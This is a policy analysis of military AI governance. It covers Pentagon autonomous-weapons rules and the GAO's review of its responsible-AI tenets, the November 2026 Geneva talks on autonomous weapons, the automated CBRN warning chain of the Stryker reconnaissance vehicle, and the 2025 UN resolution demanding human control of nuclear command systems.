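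Both readings are plausible until the text appears, and an update could help. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the definitions, since people often use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. Congress may also write its own rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee's defence bill emphasises human judgment and ultimate responsibility. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the same technologies.

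NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revised targeting manual that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. A new chapter on the future envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas today a person initiates them. It suggests that fast wars may require completely autonomous systems, and also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

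A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may well be accurate today, but Directive 3000.09 doesn't require this practice, and the manual describes a future in which it would change.

Armoured units could be among the first affected. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and robots to begin operating by October 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Army has ordered faster work on autonomous combat vehicles, for use by fiscal year 2028. "Autonomous" may mean only that the vehicles drive themselves. If they also choose which tanks to attack, they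 will need either both senior reviews or a waiver.

### Ten projects out of more than 300

The responsible-AI tenets come from a 2021 Pentagon memo. An NPR report carried by KJZZ describes six tenets that stress oversight across the department, verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies. The tenets grew out of ethical principles from 2020, which say military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

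The tenets have less force than the directive. Alissa Czyz, who led the GAO review, told NPR, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". A project that departs from the tenets doesn't necessarily break a binding instruction. The difference is smaller for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the 2020 principles and with the Pentagon's plan for putting responsible AI into practice. Military Times reported that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete as of April 2026.

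GAO published its review on 14 October 2026. It surveyed one official from each of ten projects, which included weapons as well as tools for surveillance and tactical decisions. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Their officials gave these less comfortable answers:

| Finding | Officials, out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment | 6 |
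| The project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 |
| The official did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

The six projects with identified risks are probably the least worrying result. A careful team is supposed to find risks, and a team that reports none may not have looked. It would be more useful to know how serious the risks were and whether anyone had reduced them.

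Czyz noted that some projects were at an early stage. That is a fair excuse for not knowing about monitoring, which might begin years later. It is a weaker excuse for the four projects with misaligned requirements, because requirements state what the developers must build and are set first. If the Army requires a system to be three times faster but sets no limit on wrong labels, developers will work on speed. Adding a limit after they have chosen the sensors and collected the training images could be expensive.

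An answer of "don't know" also doesn't establish that a project lacks monitoring, as "no" would. But any project that is a weapon will need monitoring, because the directive requires the services to provide for it. Monitoring matters because a recognition program can become unreliable even if its code doesn't change.

The survey is too small to show how common these problems are. Even if GAO had picked the ten projects at random from the more than 300, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. The published accounts also don't show how the answers overlap. The six projects with known risks and the four with misaligned requirements could be ten different projects, or all four could be among the six. The XM30 was one of the ten, but nobody has reported which answers were about it.

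GAO's findings about the Pentagon's own oversight don't depend on the sample of projects. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division that helps staff apply the tenets, but by February 2026 it had filled three. If those three people divided 300 projects equally, each would have 100, with a little over two working days a year for each project. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the other posts while the office was being reorganised.

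The Responsible AI Working Council, in which different parts of the Pentagon compare their experience, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. It still had no charter stating its duties or how often it should meet. GAO recommended that the Pentagon write one and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out.

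### The case for speed and the answer to it

In January 2026, nine months before the GAO report, a Pentagon memo declared that the whole department would become an "AI-first" fighting force. Explaining the reasoning in a speech that month, Hegseth complained of staffing and committee cycles that take months or years, and argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

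The argument has some merit. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, made it more fully to a House subcommittee in May. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), he recalls older programs that delivered equipment that was already obsolete or built to solve the wrong problem. A new type of drone can appear within months, and a recognition program that spends three years in review may never have been trained on it. Soldiers can die while they wait for protection.

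Pentagon officials have applied this reasoning most directly to defences against drones. Under a September 2026 order described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using a system. Lawyers should finish reviewing such weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need, and an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

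It is right to count delay as a risk, particularly when the weapon shoots at small drones and misses do little harm. But the order's requirement that officials reuse another service's test results to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat deserves more caution. Reuse makes sense for a radio or a mounting bracket, but testing recognition software against a drone over a desert may reveal little about how it performs against the same drone over a forest.

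Stanley's evidence for speed is harder to assess. He told Congress that AI had helped to cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" in the war with Iran. He later said in the same statement that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. These claims could both be true if they refer to different steps, but he doesn't say which steps he means, and he gives no figure for wrong identifications. He told the subcommittee that the question was no longer whether AI-enabled warfare works but how to expand it.

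A count of targets struck doesn't show whether it works, because the count includes mistaken strikes. Bloomberg reports that the Pentagon was investigating a strike in that war on an elementary school in Minab, next to an Iranian naval base, which killed an estimated 120 children. The report does not attribute the strike to AI. Only an investigation of individual strikes could show whether a label, an old map or a human decision caused a case like this.

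Critics reply that good oversight is part of making a weapon work. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". Operators who know a system's limits from testing can use it quickly where it is reliable. In September 2026 three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that they feared the push for adoption and experimentation had taken priority over effective governance.

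GAO's findings give the critics a good practical argument. Officials in four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that they had run into problems during the months when the council did not meet, and that more cooperation could have helped. Six of the ten parts surveyed wanted more sharing of resources and good practice. Leaving seven posts empty saves no time if project teams then have to work out the same answers separately. Hegseth's complaint is strongest against duplicate reviews and much weaker against having enough staff to answer developers' questions.

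### What the law of armed conflict requires

US soldiers remain bound by the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, whatever the Pentagon does with its directive. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) sets out the most important rules for targeting: soldiers must distinguish civilians from combatants, must not cause disproportionate civilian harm, and must take feasible precautions to protect civilians. These rules already apply to autonomous weapons and to a tank whose gunner takes advice from software.

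Recognition software can help with distinction, for example by alerting a crew that the large shape behind a wall is a bus. But its classes don't match the legal categories. A T-72 whose crew is climbing out to surrender still looks like a T-72, and the software may give it the same confidence score as before.

Proportionality depends on the expected civilian harm and military advantage of an attack, and a target label and its confidence score measure neither. Suppose the software correctly identifies an enemy tank parked beside a clinic, with a confidence score of 0.97. The commander must still judge whether the expected harm to patients and staff would be excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying the tank. That advantage is large if the tank is firing on his platoon, and smaller if it has broken down and other units have already passed it.

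The law requires "feasible" precautions, so what a crew must do depends on its time and equipment. If software finds a tank sooner, the crew can more easily spend a few seconds looking for civilians, so the law may expect more care from that crew than from one without the software.

The law also limits the simple weighing of harms that is useful for hazard alarms. A crew may not aim at people it knows to be civilians, however large the military benefit. A gunner keeps his legal duty even when a program has labelled the target. That duty is harder to meet with an autonomous weapon, because the person who switches it on may not know what it will attack, or when and where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, warns that it is difficult to comply with the rules when a weapon's effects are difficult to predict and limit.

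### The Geneva talks and the decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed additional rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 1980 treaty has 128 member states, and its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Because it covers only conventional arms, the talks do not cover nuclear command systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the talks have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

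A group of government experts nevertheless adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. The group agreed on elements that an international instrument might contain, but left open whether the instrument would be binding. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the draft text. Of these, 66 belonged to the convention, just over half its members.

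At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. According to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article that cites Reuters, about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any one of those three could have blocked it.

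The conference reached a compromise early on 21 November after negotiating all night. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The result could be a binding protocol or a set of voluntary rules.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The mandate goes further than the previous one, under which the experts only formulated elements. But the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) quotes Human Rights Watch accusing the conference of "pushing the can down the road".

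The consensus rule will still apply in 2028, and the compromise doesn't remove the objections of the states that opposed a treaty. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere. In October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, where one country can't block a vote. A treaty made that way would bind only the states that joined it, and the countries with the most advanced weapons could stay out.

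For armoured vehicles, much would depend on how the experts define selection. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. An active protection system that fires at rockets would probably remain legal, with limits on where and how crews use it, but a tank that chose infantry as targets and fired by itself would be banned. A vehicle like the one with ATLAS, whose gunner selects targets from a list, would probably fall outside the treaty, even if the gunner accepted nearly every label the software gave.

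## The Stryker reconnaissance vehicle: automated chemical, biological and nuclear warnings

The Nuclear, Biological and Chemical Reconnaissance Vehicle (NBCRV) is a version of the US Army's eight-wheeled Stryker that carries detectors for chemical, biological and radiation hazards. Its crew checks roads and areas ahead of other units, maps any contamination and warns the troops behind. Since 2018 the Army has been developing the Sensor Suite Upgrade, a set of new detectors for the vehicle with software that combines their readings and sends digital warnings. The NBCRV is probably the best documented combat vehicle that handles information about weapons of mass destruction. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover its detectors, because they are not weapons. But a wrong message from them could halt a brigade or convince a headquarters that the enemy has used a banned weapon.

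### Detectors on the vehicle, at a distance and on a drone

Crews of the older NBCRV had to get close to a hazard to examine it. *Latest sensor upgrades boost recon vehicle capabilities* (Nesaw, 2019) describes them working from a slow or stationary vehicle and sometimes driving into the hazard to take samples, which made them an easy target. Government engineers had 150 days to build a prototype that could find hazards remotely and on the move, and fit on other vehicles. They showed it to visitors in February 2019. *Collaboration Made NBCRV's Sensor Suite Upgrade Possible* (2019), from JPEO-CBRND, the Pentagon office that develops such equipment, gives 2022 as the target date for issuing the upgrade to units.

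*Nuclear Biological Chemical Reconnaissance Vehicle Sensor Suite Upgrade (NBCRV SSU)*, from the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), lists the instruments in the first version of the suite. One identifies chemical vapours directly outside the vehicle, and another warns the people inside of radiation. Three more work at a distance, which soldiers call "standoff". They look for chemical vapours, radiation sources, and airborne clouds that could contain biological agents.

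The standoff sensor detects a cloud but does not establish that it is dangerous. The crew can then send a small drone with a biological sensor to check the cloud and collect a sample. *Soldiers test new Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Recon Stryker vehicle* (Smith, 2023) shows soldiers running a sample through a hand-held test to confirm or deny the result. Each step takes longer than the one before but gives a more certain answer.

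Accounts differ on whether a crew member or the onboard software directs the drone. According to Zierow (2024), in *Sensor Suite Upgrade Reaches New Heights*, a crew member launches the drone and gives it a route, which it flies semi-autonomously between set points. *The Power of an Integrated System*, from FLIR, the company leading work on the suite, describes a drone that takes "autonomous direction from the onboard system". Both would be true if the software proposed a destination and a soldier approved the flight. The difference matters less than it would for an armed drone, since an unnecessary flight wastes only battery charge and some time.

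### From the detector to the commander

FLIR says the suite automatically combines information from several detectors and sends digital messages to warn the forces that follow. According to *Stryking a Path Forward with Sensor Suite Upgrades* (Nino, 2025), the crew monitors the sensors and reports to an operations centre, where a CBRN officer analyses the data and advises the commander. The commander makes the final decision on whether the crew should put on protective gear, carry on or change route.

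| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Raises an alarm by itself | Watch the displays |
| Closer look | Flies the drone between set points | Launch the drone and test samples |
| Combining readings | Merges data from several detectors | Judge whether the result makes sense |
| Warning message | Sends it automatically, according to the maker | Send warnings and reports, according to Army accounts |
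| Analysis | Displays the data on a shared map | CBRN officer interprets it |
| Decision | None described | Commander chooses protective gear and route |

It is unclear how the warning message is sent. In the operational test Smith describes, soldiers provided "detailed warning and reports", which fits Nino's account better than the maker's. Perhaps the suite sends a short alert at once and the crew follows with a fuller report, but no published account confirms this or specifies whether the crew can stop the first alert.

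The messages follow a standard NATO format with six types. *Enhanced incident response*, a page about Systematic's software for handling them, lists what each type is for. CBRN 1 reports an initial detection, CBRN 2 gives evaluated data, and CBRN 3 warns of an area where contamination is expected. CBRN 4 carries detailed measurements, CBRN 5 reports areas that are actually contaminated, and CBRN 6 adds further information.

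In a hypothetical case, an NBCRV's detector raises an alarm at 10:02 and the vehicle sends a CBRN 1. A second vehicle reports the same cloud at 10:05. Headquarters determines that the two reports describe one event and issues a CBRN 2. Software then predicts from the wind where the cloud will drift, and a CBRN 3 goes to the units in its path. These units have to act on a prediction because the cloud will reach them before anyone can send them a CBRN 5.

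The format separates observations, judgments and predictions, which a red tank symbol on a shared map does not. This helps only if the software preserves the distinction. If a display showed a CBRN 1 and a CBRN 5 as the same yellow patch, an officer could mistake one detector's first alarm for surveyed contamination.

Armies used to do much of this warning work by telephone. For a 2013 NATO exercise, Major Nicko Petchiny's team proposed an automated link to carry predicted hazard areas from modelling software to commanders, but the planning committee's response was "lukewarm at best" (Government of Canada, 2013). *Joint Warning and Reporting Network (JWARN)*, an assessment of an earlier American warning program from about 2005, found that some services had not adequately worked out how they would use manual reports and automatic sensor inputs.

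The Pentagon's newer software, CBRN Support to Command and Control (CSC2), is meant to put warning, reporting and hazard prediction on one screen, according to JPEO-CBRND. The U.S. Army's *CBRN Defense, Computer Software, and Command Decisions* (Gunther, 2023) adds that it should combine CBRN readings with other kinds of data in the services' command systems, and reports that a trial with Marines passed sensor data from the field to these shared maps. Software can therefore deliver a warning, but nobody has published how often such warnings are correct.

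### Machine learning and ordinary automation

Most of the automation in this chain needs no machine learning. A program following rules written by engineers can raise an alarm when a reading passes a set value, match two alarms by time and place, fill in a standard form and fly a drone along a route. DOT&E does not mention AI in its description of the NBCRV suite. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Reconnaissance Vehicle Sensor Suite Upgrade* refers only to "sensor fusion and automation features". Some detectors may use trained models to interpret their readings, but none of these accounts mentions them.

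The claims about AI concern robots. *Autonomy in Action* (Nino, 2025) describes CBRN Sensor Integration on Robotic Platforms, an Army-led effort that draws on advances in AI, machine learning and autonomy to put modular detectors on drones and ground robots. One product is a drone that searches for chemical hazards and maps them. It can steer itself around obstacles and finish its programmed mission after losing GPS or communications. Engineers have also written "algorithms that synthesize data" and software that lets several unmanned vehicles work as a team and relay messages.

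It is hard to tell from this which parts use trained models. Obstacle avoidance often does, while message relaying usually doesn't. A drone that keeps mapping without communications can't warn anyone until it reconnects. A map accurate at 10:02 may be badly out of date by 10:30, so the receiving software must show when the drone took each reading.

A related project, the Autonomous Decontamination System, is meant to clean equipment and ground with less manual labour. Mark Colgan, the lead engineer for the sensor robots, told Nino that automation lets soldiers "get the same results while remaining safe and completing the mission faster". He gave no comparison of the results, but the safety benefit is still convincing because a robot enters the contaminated area instead of a soldier.

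Any parts that do learn from data will be harder to test. Engineers can check written rules like Patriot's by reading them, but to test a trained model they need many realistic examples, and real attacks are rare. The soldiers in Smith's account practised with simulants, which are harmless substitutes for the real agents. A model trained largely on simulants and laboratory readings would face a form of domain shift in a real emergency, and there would be too little data from real attacks to correct it.

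### What the test office published in its 2025 report

The NBCRV entry in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) is mostly about the program's future. During fiscal year 2025 the Army decided to stop new investment in the Stryker after fiscal year 2026. It still wants the sensors but has not chosen another vehicle to carry them. The program office is therefore planning to test a sensor suite that could go on any platform and is reconsidering which sensors the next version needs.

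DOT&E stopped overseeing the program in July 2025 because the Army was no longer investing in the Stryker. The timing is unfortunate, because the office had approved the test plan for the first version and left while the Army was writing a new plan. A detector that works on a Stryker may behave differently on a vehicle with a different engine, electronics and mounting position. DOT&E should resume oversight when the Army picks a vehicle.

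The Army has signed two contracts with the maker, now called Teledyne FLIR. Mukherjee (2024), in *Teledyne to upgrade US Army M1135 Stryker's NBCRV Sensor Suite*, reports a five-year, $168.3 million award for initial production, and Mobility Engineering Technology reports a four-year, $74.2 million award for further development. The production award, reported in November 2024, came in the same fiscal year as the decision about the Stryker. Much of the work under these contracts may carry over to another vehicle, since the designers wanted a package they could move.

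DOT&E's 2025 entry gives the dates of the tests but no detection rates, false-alarm counts or overall verdict. The Army finished testing the first version with an operational demonstration in September 2023, held a soldier feedback session a year later and completed live-fire testing in October 2024. Smith describes a four-day test in Washington state, apparently the 2023 demonstration, in which crews dealt with 16 varied targets.

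A four-day test with 16 targets can reveal a serious fault, but it can't establish that a detector is reliable. A suite that misses one hazard in ten would still find all 16 in about one such test in five (0.9¹⁶ is 0.185). A suite that raises one false alarm a week, on average, would have more than a 50% chance of raising none in four days. The Army would need months of routine driving to measure false alarms well. This would take little extra work, because the vehicles could simply keep their detectors on during other tasks.

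DOT&E's earlier entry, *Stryker Nuclear Biological Chemical Reconnaissance Vehicle (NBCRV) Sensor Suite Upgrade (SSU)*, which covers fiscal year 2022, was more critical. It reported performance and reliability problems in individual sensors and repeated the office's concern that the program had too few systems to test. It also recommended a side-by-side test against the older NBCRV. That would have been the most informative test, since the Army needs to know whether the new vehicle warns units better than the one it already has. The 2025 entry mentions no such comparison.

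False alarms are a known problem with such detectors. DOT&E reported "numerous false alarms" in its assessment of another new chemical detector, but that detector was still in development, and the finding is not evidence about the NBCRV's detectors. Detailed results often stay secret. For example, the final evaluation of a portable biological detector will be classified, according to DOT&E's *Joint Biological Tactical Detection System (JBTDS)*. This secrecy is justified because a list of what a detector misses would help an attacker, but it means the public has to rely on people with access to the classified results to ask whether the warnings are good enough.

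*Orchestrated for Impact* (Nino, 2026) reports that 27 soldiers and several Army organisations spent two and a half weeks in September 2025 testing how well seven CBRN reconnaissance systems worked together at Aberdeen Proving Ground. The event "demonstrated successful interoperability". Testing equipment while engineers can still change it is sensible, but interoperability does not show that the alarms are accurate, since systems can share false alarms as well as true ones.

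### Two detectors and one alarm

Combining detectors can remove many false alarms, as with the XM30's radar and camera. Suppose each of two detectors responds to 90 per cent of real hazards and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless readings, and that their errors are unrelated. If the software sends a warning only when both respond, it catches 81 per cent of hazards (0.9 × 0.9) and false alarms fall to 0.01 per cent (0.01 × 0.01). If it sends a warning when either responds, it catches 99 per cent of hazards, but false alarms rise to 1.99 per cent.

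Even small percentages like these add up over many readings. The table assumes that each detector takes a reading every minute and that one reading in 10,000 falls during a real hazard. All the numbers are invented.

| Rule for sending a warning | Hazards caught per reading | False alarms | Chance that a warning is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 90% | About 14 a day | 0.9% |
| Either of two responds | 99% | About 29 a day | 0.5% |
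| Both respond | 81% | About one a week | 45% |

A unit could not put on masks 29 times a day, and after a few days its soldiers would stop trying. Requiring both detectors to agree makes the warnings usable, but it nearly doubles the share of hazardous readings that produce no warning, from 10 to 19 per cent. The detectors will usually take another reading a minute later, but that may be too late for the crew.

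In the earlier gas-attack example, the chance that an alarm from a single detector is true is just below the 1 per cent threshold for masking, while the chance when both detectors sound is well above it. But if intelligence suggests that an attack is ten times as likely as usual, the chance that a single alarm is true rises to about 8 per cent, and masking becomes the right choice. The commander or CBRN officer may have this information when the software doesn't. A good system would let them change the rule when the risk is higher and show everyone which rule is in force.

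The figures also depend heavily on the errors being unrelated. If some harmless substance set off both detectors together in 0.1 per cent of readings, while each detector's total false-alarm rate stayed at 1 per cent, joint false alarms would be about 11 times as frequent, occurring more than once a day. The chance that a joint warning is true would fall from 45 to 7 per cent.

One of the NBCRV's chemical detectors senses vapours at a distance, and the other senses only what is directly outside the vehicle. If the software waited for both to agree, it would often have to wait until the cloud reached the vehicle, which would defeat the purpose of the standoff sensor. A drone or ground robot can avoid this by taking the second reading inside the cloud while the crew stays out of it.

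The response can also increase as evidence accumulates. After a single alarm, the crew might close its hatches, stop and send the drone, which would delay one vehicle by a few minutes. Warning a whole brigade is much more disruptive. If a false alarm stopped the 87 tanks of an armoured brigade for 20 minutes each, the brigade would lose 29 tank-hours, and its stationary columns would be easier to hit. Software could reasonably start the single-vehicle response by itself but wait for a second reading before warning the brigade.

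Daniel McCormick, a Pentagon official who worked on the suite, told Nesaw that giving commanders an extra 30 seconds was worth working towards. That is enough time to close hatches and put on a mask, and an approval step could easily use it up. This is the best argument for sending the first local warning automatically. Finding out who released the substance will take an officer far more than 30 seconds in any case.

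### Taking cover and assigning blame

Soldiers can protect themselves from a hazard without knowing who caused it. European Security & Defence's *Military Support to Civil Authorities in CBRN Incidents* (2022) compares a chlorine tank that leaks after a transport accident with one that leaks because of terrorism. Most of the response is the same. The differences are the perpetrator's intent and perhaps some of the forensic work afterwards.

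An NBCRV in the path of that chlorine should therefore send the same warning in both cases. It can't identify the cause, because even a correct reading shows only that a substance was present at a certain place and time. A shell from either side, a careless worker or a burst valve could each have released the chlorine.

Each added claim makes the conclusion less certain. The joint alarm in the example has a 45 per cent chance of being true. If half of such hazards are deliberate and the enemy is behind nine in ten of those, the chance that the enemy has attacked with chemicals is about 20 per cent (0.45 × 0.5 × 0.9). That is high enough to justify wearing a mask but far too low to justify accusing a government, let alone retaliating.

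NATO's published concept for CBRN defence (NATO, 2025) places attribution, the naming of whoever was responsible, after forensic investigators have provided evidence. The process is "fundamentally in the hands of the stricken nation". The bodies that implement the relevant treaties can provide experts and fact-finding teams, and NATO plays only a supporting role.

Such evidence usually begins with a physical sample and a record of who has handled it. According to the 2022 test report, the first version of the upgrade would lose the older vehicle's ability to collect samples from inside its protected cabin for later laboratory analysis. The drone partly replaces this ability, since it can collect biological samples. Still, the upgraded vehicle is better at finding hazards early than at gathering evidence, and an army that needs both will have to send in specialists afterwards.

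Governments also have reason to attribute an attack quickly. NATO warns that an adversary may use CBRN materials to create ambiguity and delay attribution, and may spread disinformation after an incident. If a government takes months to reach a finding, false accounts have more time to spread. Automating the judgment wouldn't solve this, since a wrong accusation would help those spreading disinformation. Governments would gain more by getting samples to laboratories quickly and saying early on what they know, for example that troops have detected a hazard and the cause is under investigation.

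The software can help by wording warnings carefully. A detector can support "Possible chemical hazard, take protective action". "Chemical attack" adds a claim about intent, and a headquarters that receives those words from ten vehicles may stop asking where they came from. Army Chemical Review, the journal of the US Army's chemical corps, notes that the Army's 2013 manual on CBRN reconnaissance, *ATP 3-11.37*, established four levels of hazard identification. If every message carried its level, a reader could tell a first alarm from a result that somebody had checked.

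In published accounts, the NBCRV suite informs the commander's decisions about protective gear and route, but plays no part in attribution or in choosing a response. The risk is that people higher in the chain of command will reuse its messages for those purposes, most seriously if a report of a nuclear hazard reaches someone who is considering using nuclear weapons. Marking the messages "for protection only, cause not established" would at least make it harder to reuse them this way by accident.

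### Who may see, change and release a report

A hazard warning should reach everyone in danger, but a digital one can miss some of them. The older NBCRV could physically mark a contaminated area. The DOT&E report for 2022 found that the first version of the upgrade would mark it only on the Army's digital map, with no physical markers to warn soldiers on foot, allies with different mapping systems or civilians. A robot that put out signs would need only modest automation and might save more lives than a better display.

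Armies have reasons to restrict some of the information. NATO shares it with partners and other organisations under its policies and security agreements, and a full sensor record could reveal where the vehicle is and how well its detectors work. A public warning can be much shorter, because people at risk only need to know where the hazard is, when it will reach them and what to do. A system could release those details widely and keep the raw readings, laboratory results and any suspicions about the source for investigators.

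Nobody should be able to alter an original reading. If a reading was wrong, the CBRN officer can send a correction that refers to it, so the record shows both. Investigators will want to know what the detector measured before anyone interpreted it. The record also protects a crew that acted reasonably on a false alarm.

Cancelling a warning deserves stricter control than sending one, because a forged all-clear could lead soldiers to take off masks they need, whereas a forged alarm would make them wear masks unnecessarily. On the earlier figures, they should stay protected until the chance of a hazard falls below 1 per cent. If two independent detectors gave no alarm, that chance would fall from 45 per cent to about 0.8 per cent. Two readings without an alarm from the same broken detector would not be evidence of safety, which is a good reason for a person to check the instruments before declaring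 an area safe. NATO also expects attackers to target CBRN communications and data, so the network should verify who sent a cancellation.

Nino's chain from crew to commander suggests a reasonable way to divide the authority to release reports. The vehicle or its crew could warn neighbouring units without waiting for headquarters. The CBRN officer could then confirm the warning, extend it to a wider area or cancel it. A commander who wants an advance to continue might be tempted to withhold a warning. An automatic local alarm prevents this, although he still decides whether the unit goes on in masks. The government would make any statement about who was responsible, after investigators had examined samples that the crew may never have seen.

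## The UN demand for human control of nuclear command systems

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including any that contain AI. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution, although several have promised that a human will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Some of these promises cover only that decision, while others also cover the warnings and assessments that a leader sees beforehand. If a radiation alarm from a reconnaissance vehicle ever reached a leader, only the broader promises would apply to it.

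### What the Assembly demanded

Mexico had been consulting other governments on the text since July 2025. Its representative presented the draft to the Assembly's disarmament committee on 30 October and stressed that it created no new process and had no budget implications, according to an automatic transcript, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (UN Transcripts, 2025). The committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) dates that vote to 6 November, but the Japanese broadcaster NHK had already reported it on 1 November. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The other 22 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

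In the first of the four operative paragraphs of its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. This applies whether or not the systems use AI. That is sensible, because software that follows written rules can also be wrong, as the Patriot air defence system's software was in 2003.

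The second paragraph urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that systems with AI will stay under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks states to tell other governments, voluntarily and without harming their national security, how they put this into practice. The remaining paragraphs call for work on shared understandings in existing disarmament forums and put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

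RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from a Singapore school of international studies, notes that the UN resolution has no legal force and leaves open what counts as control or oversight. The resolution's first paragraph might require only that an officer watch a screen, or it might require that he be able to inspect the data behind every warning. The wording about initiating decisions is clearer but easier to satisfy. A program could tell a president that an attack was under way and recommend a response, and the government could still say that the president had made the decision.

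### Why no nuclear-armed state voted for it

France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the resolution, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained.

RSIS summarises the reasons several of them gave. Russia thought the Assembly should not take up the subject until the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command systems, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan argued that the text left out risks beyond those systems and overlooked how much nuclear-armed states differ in how they manage them and what they disclose.

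The American, British and French description of the text is accurate. The Assembly mentions potential benefits of AI only for disarmament, such as verifying that states have kept their promises. But a government can believe that AI improves missile warning and still accept a demand for human control, so the omission is a rather weak reason to vote against the whole text. RSIS suspects that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their behaviour. That seems more likely to explain at least the strength of their opposition.

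Britain and France apparently objected to the nuclear text in particular, since neither voted against a broader resolution on military AI, nor abstained, when the Assembly adopted it the same day by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States opposed both resolutions. According to Klare, its delegation said the broader one risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology, though the United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024. The broader resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes as the first of its kind under UN auspices.

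Russia's argument has some merit, because the states that run these systems know how they work and might speak more openly in a small group. But confining the discussion to that group would also let them postpone the subject for as long as they liked. The resolution imposes no particular design, so it is hard to see what they would need to settle in private first.

Some governments that voted against the resolution support human control. In its preamble, the Assembly takes note of earlier promises of human control by China, the United States, France and the United Kingdom, three of which voted against the resolution. The resolution quotes no comparable promise from Russia, North Korea, Israel or Pakistan.

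### The following year

The subject was on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, but nobody seems to have reported a vote on a successor text. The disarmament committee did vote on other nuclear resolutions that autumn, including a Japanese text on abolishing nuclear weapons, which it approved by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The 2025 demand does not lapse without a new vote, but it gains little weight if governments don't return to it.

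On 19 October, India's representative, Manish Tewari, told the committee that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions" and that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) presents this as a call for a human in the loop, but its quotations from Tewari cover only that decision. India had abstained on a text with a wider scope ten months earlier, and Tewari's statement goes no further than India was willing to go then.

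Mexico, the resolution's main sponsor, was still promoting it in November. Its foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, told reporters in Madrid that AI must never decide to use weapons of mass destruction, according to La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026). His summary includes chemical and biological weapons, which the resolution does not cover, and mentions only the decision to use weapons, although the Assembly asked for more.

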